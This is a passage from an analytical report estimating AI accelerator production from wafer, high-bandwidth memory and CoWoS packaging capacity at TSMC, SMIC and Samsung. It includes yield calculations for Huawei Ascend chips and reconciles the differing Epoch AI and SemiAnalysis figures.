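Samsung publishes neither wafer output nor yields for its 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm processes, but subtraction gives a rough figure for output. If TSMC has about 90% of leading-edge capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, its 4.7 million wafers in 2026 imply about 520,000 for everyone else. Subtracting Intel's 180,000 to 360,000 leaves 160,000 to 340,000 wafers for Samsung, or 13,000 to 28,000 a month. This estimate is shaky because a TSMC share of 88% would raise Samsung's total by more than 100,000 wafers. It also omits Intel's older leading-edge lines, and including them would lower Samsung's total.

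Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is splitting work on two chips, AI5 and AI6, between Samsung and TSMC. Samsung's orders are therefore weak evidence of its yields, since Tesla can shift wafers to whichever foundry delivers more good dies. They are also a poor measure of accelerator output, because Tesla designs these chips largely for cars and robots, and only those it installs in data centres count as AI accelerators here.

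Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to the same article. The part it supplies could be anything from a networking chip to an accelerator die, and a forecast depends heavily on which it is.

A forecast that counts only TSMC, Intel and SMIC leaves out Samsung's output. Suppose Samsung makes 250,000 leading-edge wafers in 2027 and a tenth of them carry accelerator dies. If each of those wafers supplied as much computing power as a wafer of H100s, they would add about a million H100e. With 0.3 defects per cm², three times the figure used for TSMC, they would add half a million. The omission could therefore be as large as Huawei's entire output, but it would still be small compared with a world total of tens of millions of H100e.

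### How SMIC prints fine lines with older machines

The older machines that SMIC uses print with light of a longer wavelength than extreme-ultraviolet machines do. The finest pattern that one exposure can print is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor *k*₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. SMIC's best machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an *NA* of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an *NA* of 0.33, it could in theory print a line every 20 nm.

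To make finer lines, SMIC has to build up the pattern in stages, a method called multipatterning. In one version, the factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, then removes the original lines and leaves the film standing. Each original line had two sides, so there are now twice as many lines, half as far apart. Doing this once reduces the spacing from 72 nm to 36 nm, and doing it again reduces it to 18 nm, which is fine enough for the 28 nm spacing on TSMC's N5. The factory then uses more masks to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

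In principle, the older machines can make chips at 7 nm and even 5 nm, but Epoch AI expects further progress this way to lower throughput and raise costs. SMIC doesn't publish a step count, but TSMC's N5, where one extreme-ultraviolet exposure can replace four older steps, is a rough guide. At that ratio, a chip with ten such layers would need 40 steps instead of 10. If every step left 0.005 defects per cm² (an invented figure), those layers would add 0.20 defects per cm² instead of 0.05. Under the Poisson model, the share of 400 mm² dies free of these defects would fall from 82% to 45%.

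The defect models don't capture losses from misalignment. Each layer has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and one that doesn't can ruin dies across much of the wafer.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes SMIC's 7 nm-class yields as poor, especially for dies as large as Huawei's. It also says SMIC can keep expanding under export controls because some older lithography machines that can make 7 nm-class chips remain legal to sell to China, and because Chinese companies stockpiled other tools before new restrictions took effect.

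### Why Huawei shrank its dies

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI, which gives both areas, thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many 910C dies came from TSMC while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The table shows the difference at 0.3 defects per cm². SMIC's actual defect density is secret, but another illustration from Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, which implies a similar 0.26 defects per cm² under the Poisson model. The table uses Murphy's formula and the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for the 910C.

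| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 76 | 137 |
| Expected defects per die | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Flawless dies | 19%, or 14 per wafer | 34%, or 46 per wafer |
| Accelerators per wafer, flawless dies only | 6 | 19 |
| Saleable dies if half the area tolerates a defect | 40%, or 30 per wafer | 57%, or 77 per wafer |
| Accelerators per wafer, with salvage | 12 | 31 |
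| H100e per accelerator | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100e per wafer, with salvage | 10 | 16 |

If Huawei could sell only flawless dies, the smaller design would give more than three times as many accelerators per wafer. Half of that gain comes from fitting more dies on the wafer and half from the higher yield. Salvaging partly defective dies reduces the advantage to about 2.5 times, because it helps large dies more.

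Huawei's 950 is slower than its 910C by this measure, but a SMIC wafer supplies about 60% more computing power when used for 950s than for 910Cs. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 H100e per 910C.

The larger die made sense while TSMC was supplying it. TSMC reported 0.09 defects per cm² for its 7 nm process. At that rate, 57% of 665 mm² dies would be flawless, or 43 per wafer instead of 14.

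### Does N+3 belong in a "5 nm or better" count?

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, a 7 nm-class process. N+3 has a density of about 113 million transistors per mm², half that of the N3P process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

Including N+3 would also distort the calculation. SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027, which covers its older 7 nm lines as well as N+3, would add about 14% to TSMC's 6.1 million wafers. Treating all these wafers alike would overstate SMIC's share of computing power, because a wafer of Ascend 950s supplies about 16 H100e, while a wafer of Rubin dies supplies about 170.

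### Many wafers, few accelerators

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative. If these are year-end figures and growth is steady, SMIC could process 630,000 wafers in 2026 and 840,000 in 2027. At the rate in the table, the 2026 wafers could supply almost 20 million Ascend 950s, or about 10 million H100e. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e.

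The two estimates are compatible because Huawei needs only a small part of SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI's total includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 35,000 wafers. The other 430,000 chips are 910Cs, which would take another 35,000 wafers if SMIC made every die. Together, the two chips would use 11% of SMIC's capacity for the year, or 21% if Huawei could sell only flawless dies.

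SMIC didn't have to make all the dies for the 430,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. By their figures, the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have used about 2.5 million dies, assuming one die per 910B (the older model), two per 910C and a packaging yield of 80%. About 400,000 TSMC dies could therefore have been left for 2026, or more if SMIC supplied some of the earlier chips. On the same assumptions, the 430,000 910Cs would need about 1.1 million.

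TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years, so those sales reveal very little about SMIC's yields.

### China's memory limit

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps Huawei from using more of SMIC's capacity. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China. Chinese buyers had already stockpiled HBM, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement. They estimate the total from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips with eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its share of the stockpile in 2026.

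China is only beginning to produce its own HBM. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has plenty of factory capacity but has converted little of it to HBM. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's figures, models CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. It assumes that each accelerator is finished five months after production starts on its memory wafers.

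Epoch AI builds its estimate of 1.5 million chips from these memory sources. The H100e column follows from its totals and chip ratings.

| Memory source for 2026 | Chip | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
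| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which avoid the HBM shortage because they don't use HBM. The 950PR has the same compute die as the 950DT but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei sells it for processing prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. An H100e total counts the two versions equally, so it overstates the 950PR's performance when generating text.

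The smuggling estimate is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. If the true quantity were half or double the estimate, the year's total would change by less than 5%.

### Other estimates of Chinese output

The main estimates of Huawei's 2025 production are close. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Ascends, and Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000. The latter reject a widely reported figure of 200,000 as far too low, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. The example above supports this, since 5% of the 2026 wafers would supply about 950,000 saleable 910C dies. But this argument only covers wafer supply, and a lower figure might still have been right for chips made entirely in China.

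Estimates for 2026 differ much more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would produce fewer Ascends than in 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is five or six times as many, and it matches what the *Wall Street Journal* reported as Huawei's own expectation.

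The two forecasts nearly agree on Chinese HBM, however, which Epoch AI thinks will support 240,000 chips. Epoch AI's higher total comes mostly from the 950PR and from foreign HBM that Huawei hadn't yet used. Patel and colleagues didn't count chips like the 950PR because they had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. If Huawei struggles to sell the 950PR, the lower forecast will prove closer in practice.

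At the other extreme, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. At the yields in the table, that would take about 410,000 wafers, or two thirds of SMIC's capacity. In theory, SMIC could supply that many, but only by giving up much of its other work. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, which might add wafers but wouldn't relieve the memory shortage.

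Estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ. The unnamed sources in KrASIA's story put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, while SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's alone at 45,000. At 20,000 a month, SMIC would complete 240,000 wafers a year. The Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need 70,000 to 133,000 of those, and 40 million Huawei phones would need roughly 130,000, assuming a 70% yield and thus about 300 good phone processors per wafer. SMIC would then be nearly full, and a larger supply of memory would help Huawei much less than it would under SemiAnalysis's figures.

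Epoch AI estimates that China has had about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. That share includes imported chips as well as those China makes, so we can't use it to work out how much SMIC can add.

### Huawei's output in 2027

With the stockpile gone, Huawei's output in 2027 depends mainly on how quickly CXMT expands. If CXMT's HBM production rises steadily between the year-end figures, the wafers used for 2027's accelerators will average about 32,000 a month, three to four times the 2026 rate. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall from 75% to 70% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Huawei would then have enough memory for about 800,000 chips like the 950DT, or 400,000 H100e. This estimate falls between the 120,000 H100e that Chinese HBM supports in 2026 and the nearly 1 million that Epoch AI projects for 2028.

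Another 750,000 chips without HBM would raise the total to about 800,000 H100e. Huawei's published roadmap doesn't include more of these chips, so this is an assumption, but the company has a strong reason to keep making them while HBM is scarce. In the high case, Huawei could make twice as many of these chips and smuggle in as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, for a total of about 1.6 million H100e. In the low case, it has only Chinese HBM and makes 400,000 H100e.

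Other Chinese designers would add about a quarter to each figure if Huawei keeps the 80% share of domestic AI computing power that Epoch AI assumes. That gives the range of 0.5 to 2 million H100e for SMIC.

Even the high case would use only about 15% of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027. Under the SemiAnalysis capacity estimate, halving SMIC's wafer count would not change China's accelerator output, but a change in CXMT's HBM production would affect it almost immediately.

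## What share of leading-edge wafers goes to AI chips?

AI accelerators used about 11% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2025 and will probably use about 16% in 2026 and 19% in 2027. Published figures range from 7% to 86%, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts only accelerator dies, from four designers, as a share of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis also counts the host processors and networking chips used with accelerators, and gives the total as a share of 3 nm wafers alone.

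### How Epoch AI counts accelerator wafers

Chip designers don't say how many wafers they buy, so Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced and works backwards. For each model, the calculation is

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{accelerators produced}}{\text{accelerators' worth of dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

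A count based on sales alone would miss chips that were made but never sold, such as the H20s that Nvidia wrote off when the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that there were 600,000 to 700,000 of these chips, each with one H100-sized die. With 60 dies per wafer, a saleable yield of 67% and a packaging yield of 97%, 650,000 of them used about 17,000 wafers.

Sales also lag behind production. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks, which includes the 12 weeks mentioned earlier. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the model assigns 10/13 of the wafers used for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter and 3/13 to the same quarter.

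Unsold stock is harder to count because companies report it in dollars. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished products and $8.8 billion of partly assembled ones. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the total to GPUs and divides by the cost of making each chip, including its dies, memory, packaging and smaller parts. An H200 costs an estimated $3,480 to make, so the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock account for $2.4 billion of the finished products.

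Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the two companies' unfinished chips, so Epoch AI has no inventory figure to use and extrapolates from chip sales instead. Amazon's Trainium2 shipments grew about 17% a quarter during 2025 and reached 335,000 in the fourth quarter, which suggests about 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC would have completed most of the wafers for those 390,000 chips before the end of 2025.

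The method has errors in both directions. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so some wafers counted in 2025 belong to 2026, but Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft. It puts their wafers in an "Other" category along with phone chips, unused capacity and the model's errors, so that category doesn't measure spare capacity.

### Why Epoch AI has published 10%, 11% and 12%

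Epoch AI's current method puts AI chips' share of leading-edge wafers at about 10% in 2025 and 7.1% in 2024. An older Epoch AI analysis gives about 12% for 2025. The two differ mainly in the period they use for total wafer supply.

The older analysis assumed a 16-week lag, so it compared 2025's chips with the wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. It approximated that supply as a third of 2024's output plus two thirds of 2025's, or 3.2–3.5 million wafers worldwide. The current version estimates each quarter separately, and its four quarters of 2025 total 3.83 million. Twelve percent of 3.38 million, near the middle of the older range, is 406,000 wafers, which would be 10.6% of 3.83 million. Both versions cover twelve months of supply, but the current one starts and ends later, when TSMC was making more wafers, and that explains most of the gap.

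Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a third figure, about 11% "in 2024 and 2025". If the share was 7.1% in 2024, 11% can't be right for both years and is best read as a loose description of 2025. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed no revisions after the first release, so the 10% figure is still current.

The arithmetic can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates that the four designers spent $3.1 billion on logic wafers in 2024 and $7.0 billion in 2025. At $17,500 per wafer, that spending would buy 177,000 wafers in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, or 7.1% and 10.4% of world supply.

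The 10% share of world capacity has to be converted to a share of TSMC's capacity before it can go into a forecast, because TSMC makes all of these designers' leading-edge accelerator dies. Epoch AI's world total of 3.83 million wafers assumes that TSMC has 90% of leading-edge capacity. Ten percent of that total is 383,000 wafers, which is 11% of TSMC's 3.4 million.

The 11% share also applies only to the total used to calculate it. Epoch AI calculates the number of accelerator wafers from chip counts and yields, and uses the wafer price only to estimate the total. If wafers cost 10% more than it assumes, TSMC made fewer of them and the accelerator share was about 12%, but the number of accelerator wafers was still 383,000. Multiplying the original total by the 12% share would overcount accelerator wafers by 38,000.

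### Why the share is rising

In 2025, nearly all accelerators were made on the 5 nm family of processes. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more N3 wafers that year than all four accelerator designers combined. The designers then moved to N3 at almost the same time. According to Chiam and colleagues, Google's TPU v7 was in production on N3 in 2025, wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 started in early 2026, and Nvidia is moving to N3 as it goes from Blackwell to Rubin. AMD's MI350 series was already on N3. Its successor, the MI400, uses N3 for some dies and N2 for its main compute dies.

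The chips that support the accelerators are also moving to N3. Nvidia's Vera processor, which manages the Rubin GPUs in each server, is made entirely on N3. So are Nvidia's new NVLink switch for connecting the GPUs in a rack, several switches that connect racks to each other, and the signal processors inside optical cables.

Phone makers are leaving N3 at the same time. In *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 podcast interview, the founder of SemiAnalysis said that Apple is moving its newest chips to N2, where it will have most of the wafers in 2026 and close to half in 2027. Expensive memory is also raising phone prices, which Chiam and colleagues expected to reduce phone sales. But phone chips that move to N2 still use leading-edge wafers, so AI's share of N3 can rise much faster than its share of all leading-edge wafers.

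Epoch AI says AI companies could expand their share by outbidding other customers, because phone and computer chips use the same wafers. But early commitments seem to have mattered at least as much as price. Patel says Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did, and that when Google asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. He also says TSMC would rather allocate wafers to Amazon's Graviton server CPUs than to its Trainium AI chips, because TSMC expects CPU demand to grow more steadily.

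Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices, but by June TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported an expected increase in the second half of the year. Higher prices haven't driven Apple out. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon had recently gained more of N3.

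### What the 60% and 86% measure

Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, host processors and networking chips together. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* describes the 86% as going to "AI accelerators" alone, which would overstate the number of accelerator wafers by roughly a factor of two.

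Converting these percentages into wafer counts requires an estimate of N3 output. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that N3 capacity was 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. TechNode gives 160,000–175,000 for the second quarter of 2026, which fits that path. If TSMC runs its N3 lines at full capacity and that capacity stays at 210,000 wafers a month through the second half of 2027, it will produce about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027.

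The central estimate from TSMC's revenue was somewhat higher for 2026, at 2.1 million. The capacity figures fit SemiAnalysis's percentages better, because its count for the end of 2025 (385,000 wafers in the quarter, or 128,000 a month) falls within the range that 정 reports. Applying those percentages to the capacity figures gives about 1.1 million N3 wafers for AI in 2026 and 2.1 million in 2027.

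How many of those wafers carry accelerator dies is not public. An example in the same SemiAnalysis article gives the best clue.

### How many Rubins a phone maker's wafers would supply

Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. The 109,000 wafers released could make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, given enough memory and packaging. Dividing by the number of wafers gives

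$$\frac{700{,}000}{109{,}000} \approx 6.4 \text{ Rubins} \qquad \frac{1{,}500{,}000}{109{,}000} \approx 13.7 \text{ TPU v7s}$$

per wafer. The geometric calculation gave about 19 for an accelerator with two 830 mm² dies, three times the figure for Rubin. For the TPU v7 the same method gives at least 18, even if Google's dies are as large as lithography allows.

The Rubin figure almost certainly includes chips other than GPU dies. If it covered only GPU dies, the saleable yield would have to be 22%, which is far below Epoch AI's range of 50–85% and hard to believe for a process that entered volume production in 2022.

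Nvidia's rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and 36 NVLink switch chips, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), so each Rubin comes with half a Vera and half a switch. Vera's main die is as large as a single exposure allows, and the switch is also a single die. If the switch is the same size as the others, each Rubin needs three full-size dies from N3 wafers, rather than only the two in the GPU itself.

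Yield probably explains another part of the gap. If the TPU v7 has two dies of the maximum size and the example counts only those dies, 13.7 chips per wafer implies a saleable yield of about 50%. The table applies these two changes to Rubin and keeps the packaging yield at 97%.

| Dies counted for each Rubin | Saleable yield | Rubins per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPU dies | 67% | 19 |
| Two GPU dies, half a Vera, half a switch | 67% | 13 |
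| Two GPU dies, half a Vera, half a switch | 50% | 10 |
| SemiAnalysis's example | Not stated | 6.4 |

At a 50% yield, each Rubin would need another 1.5 full-size dies' worth of silicon to close the rest of the gap. Some of that is in Rubin and Vera's separate small dies for input and output, the two network chips for each GPU, and the switches and optical cables between racks. But 1.5 dies still seems like a lot, so SemiAnalysis may also have assumed yields below 50% for Rubin's first year. Its article doesn't give the assumed yield, and rounding in the 0.7 million could put the result anywhere from 5.9 to 6.9.

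A second figure from Patel's interview supports the same conclusion. He says that filling a gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubins takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. A Rubin draws 1.8 kilowatts in the lower of its two standard power settings, so a gigawatt could run at most 556,000 of them, or 10 per wafer, even with no power left for cooling or other chips. At 6.4 per wafer, there would be 352,000 Rubins with 2.8 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a GPU and its share of the other equipment. At 19 per wafer, each would get less than 1 kilowatt. Both of Patel's figures come from SemiAnalysis and probably share the same assumptions, but they still have to fit within the physical power limit.

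Nvidia's 2025 production looks different, because Epoch AI's count leaves out host processors and switches. Nvidia's 7.4% of world supply was about 283,000 wafers. By late 2025 it had shipped three million Blackwell packages, and it also had 650,000 written-off H20s and 700,000 stockpiled H200s. Together these chips contain about 7.4 million dies, or 26 per wafer. The true number per wafer is probably higher, because the die total leaves out the H20s and H200s that Nvidia sold and the Blackwells it was still making, although TSMC made the wafers for some of the earliest chips in 2024.

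The geometric method gives 38 dies per wafer after packaging losses, while SemiAnalysis's example gives 13 GPU dies per wafer for Rubin. Nvidia's wafers in 2025 therefore each supplied at least twice as many GPU dies as the example implies. The difference shows how much the answer depends on which chips the wafers have to supply. It isn't an independent test of yield, because Epoch AI used its own yield assumptions to estimate the 283,000 wafers.

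A forecaster can use either definition of AI share, but the number of chips per wafer has to match it. A wafer that carries only Rubin GPU dies supplies about 170 H100e. A wafer in SemiAnalysis's broader AI category supplies 6.4 Rubins, or about 56 H100e. Applying the 170 figure to the 86% share would overstate Rubin production threefold.

### Both estimates on one basis

The Rubin example also gives a rough split of wafers between GPU dies and the other chips in Nvidia's systems. At a 50% yield, a wafer used only for GPU dies would make 14 Rubins. The example's 6.4 Rubins per wafer is 45% of that, so GPU dies would take 45% of the wafers. At a 67% yield, the GPU share falls to a third. If Vera and the switch were the only other chips on N3, the GPU share would be two thirds.

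The TPU example allows for much less additional silicon, so accelerators probably account for a higher fraction of Google's AI wafers. The estimates below assume that accelerators take half of all AI wafers on N3.

The total also has to include accelerators made on other processes. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. If Blackwells make up 60% of the 5.9 million GPUs that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year, they need about 0.19 million wafers from the 5 nm family, and the last Trainium2s bring the total to roughly 0.2 million. The table's 2027 figure of 0.15 million wafers, which covers the remaining Blackwells and the first accelerators on N2 and A16, is little more than a guess.

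| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's leading-edge wafers | 3.4 million | 4.7 million | 6.1 million |
| N3 wafers used for AI, including host processors and networking | Not estimated | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| N3 wafers used for accelerators | Under 0.05 million | 0.55 million | 1.0 million |
| Accelerator wafers on other processes | About 0.35 million | 0.2 million | 0.15 million |
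| All accelerator wafers | 0.38 million | 0.75 million | 1.2 million |
| **Accelerators as a share of leading-edge wafers** | **11%** | **16%** | **19%** |
| Share including host processors and networking | About 15% | About 29% | About 37% |
| Accelerators as a share of N3 alone | Under 5% | 29% | 43% |

In the row that includes host processors and networking, the table adds a third to the accelerator wafers on older processes to account for these chips in the 5 nm family. This assumption is based on a Blackwell rack, which has one Grace processor for every two GPUs and one switch chip for every four. The 15% for 2025 is especially rough because many of Nvidia's GPUs that year were used with other companies' processors.

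The two organisations' figures are consistent when both count only accelerators and divide by all of TSMC's leading-edge wafers. On that basis, Epoch AI's 10% becomes 11% and SemiAnalysis's 86% becomes 19%. The number of accelerator wafers still triples in two years, but TSMC's total output also grows, and the phone chips that leave N3 move to N2, so they stay in the total.

The split between accelerators and other AI chips is the largest source of error. Accelerators' share of all leading-edge wafers is 12% in 2026 and 14% in 2027 if they take a third of AI's N3 wafers, and 20% and 25% if they take two thirds. The 86% figure for AI's share of N3 in 2027 is a forecast from March 2026, and phone makers might keep more of N3 than SemiAnalysis expected. If AI took 75% instead, the central estimate of accelerators' share of all leading-edge wafers that year would be 17%.

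### Checking the estimate against TSMC's growth figure

TSMC has published one relevant figure, a projection that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, an average of 82% a year, as Reuters reported in May 2026. TSMC gave no wafer counts for either year, so the projection can only be used to check growth estimates. It also covers demand rather than shipments, and its 2022 base must include 7 nm wafers, because Nvidia's main accelerator then was the A100.

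An 11-fold increase to 0.75 million accelerator wafers in 2026 implies about 68,000 in 2022. Epoch AI's figure of 177,000 for 2024 would then be 2.6 times the 2022 level, and the 2026 figure would be 4.2 times that of 2024. Such growth is plausible because the boom in demand began in late 2022 and new packaging capacity took time to build.

The broader definition fits TSMC's projection much worse. If all 1.3 million wafers in 2026 (1.1 million for AI on N3 and 0.2 million on other processes) carried accelerators, the projection would imply 118,000 accelerator wafers in 2022. The number would then have grown only 50% from 2022 to 2024 and more than sevenfold from 2024 to 2026. The projection therefore supports leaving host processors and networking chips out of the accelerator count.

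A 16% share may be slightly high for 2026. Growing Epoch AI's 383,000 wafers by 82% gives 0.7 million, or 15% of TSMC's total. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia also suggests that 16% is high. At 19 accelerators per wafer, the forecast 5.9 million GPUs need about 310,000 wafers. A 16% share is about 750,000 wafers, which leaves 440,000 for Google, Amazon, AMD and the chips that will reach buyers in early 2027. That is generous unless N3 yields are well below those of the 5 nm family.

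## Do packaging and memory limit output more than wafers do?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the scarcest input to AI chips in late 2026. TSMC's 3 nm wafers are a close second, and packaging, the main limit two years ago, is now third. A 2027 forecast based on wafer capacity is therefore an upper limit, and a memory shortage could keep production below it.

### The scarcest input sets the total

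Every accelerator needs logic dies, a place on a packaging wafer and a set of memory stacks. Extra wafers can't make up for missing memory, so production is the smallest of the three totals that the inputs allow:

$$A = y \times \min\left(L\,g,\; C\,k,\; \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

Here *A* is the number of working accelerators and *y* is the packaging yield. *L* is the number of logic wafers, each of which supplies dies for *g* accelerators. *C* is the number of CoWoS packaging wafers, each of which holds *k* packages. *M* is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and *m* is the amount each accelerator carries.

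Suppose that in 2025 TSMC and the memory makers had devoted all the capacity they could to Nvidia's B300, which has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. The packaging yield is 97%, as before.

| Input | Supply in 2025 | Use | B300s it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2.17 million (5 nm family) | Dies for 19.8 accelerators per wafer | 42 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 16 packages per wafer | 10 million |
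| HBM | 2.6 billion gigabytes | 288 gigabytes per accelerator | 8.8 million |

Memory sets the limit at 8.8 million B300s. This figure is the roughest because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars ($35 billion in 2025). *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports TrendForce's 2026 price as $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13.40 per gigabyte, which the table uses to convert dollars to memory capacity. At $12 per gigabyte, memory would have allowed 9.8 million B300s, almost the same as packaging.

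The figure of 42 million depends on the assumption that AI companies could have bought every 5 nm wafer, which is no longer true. They used about 383,000 leading-edge wafers, enough for 7.3 million B300s. AI's small share of leading-edge wafers doesn't prove that wafers were plentiful, because wafers would still have been the tightest input if other customers' contracts had kept AI companies from getting more.

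A shortage in any other part or production step could also limit total chip output. In *AI瓶颈大辩论*, 鲍 gives the package substrate, small capacitors and wafer testing as examples.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the trade press. The last column assumes capacity grows steadily between year-ends.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Total for the year |
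|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 0.3 million |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 0.65 million |
| 2026 | About 130,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2027 (planned) | At least 200,000 | 2.0 million |

Epoch AI collected the figures for 2023 to 2025 and expected TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers by the end of 2026. Equipment makers have since said that TSMC had planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). They described the 200,000 planned for 2027 as a minimum. Optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year, which would raise the 2027 total to about 2.3 million wafers. In *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI forecasts slower growth, reaching 260,000 only by 2028.

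Packaging can expand faster than wafer production because it needs simpler machines. Chip factories take years to build, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Packaging also costs less, and TSMC set aside only 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. But in July TSMC still hadn't divided the equipment orders among its suppliers, who worried about delivering on time. A machine ordered in September 2026 would arrive between April and June 2027 at the earliest, too late to contribute to much of that year's output.

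### Packages per packaging wafer

Laying packages out on a grid gives an estimate of how many fit on a wafer. An H100 has one die with three memory positions on each side. With 11 mm stacks and 2 mm added in each direction for gaps, it needs a rectangle of about 50 by 35 mm. The usable 294 mm circle fits 28 of these, which matches the top of the range from the dies-per-wafer formula.

Suppose a B300 has two full-size dies side by side, with four memory stacks along each long edge. The rectangle grows to about 54 by 57 mm, and 16 fit on a wafer. The formula would give only 10 or 11 because it overstates the loss at the rim for such large shapes. If TSMC's largest package in production, at about 4,700 mm², were square, only nine would fit.

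Packaging needs therefore grow faster than the number of accelerators. SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce attributes the shortage partly to larger packages. Packaging needs per unit of computing power are falling, however, because a packaging wafer carries 40 H100e of B300s, compared with 28 H100e of H100s, before losses.

### Is there enough packaging for the wafers?

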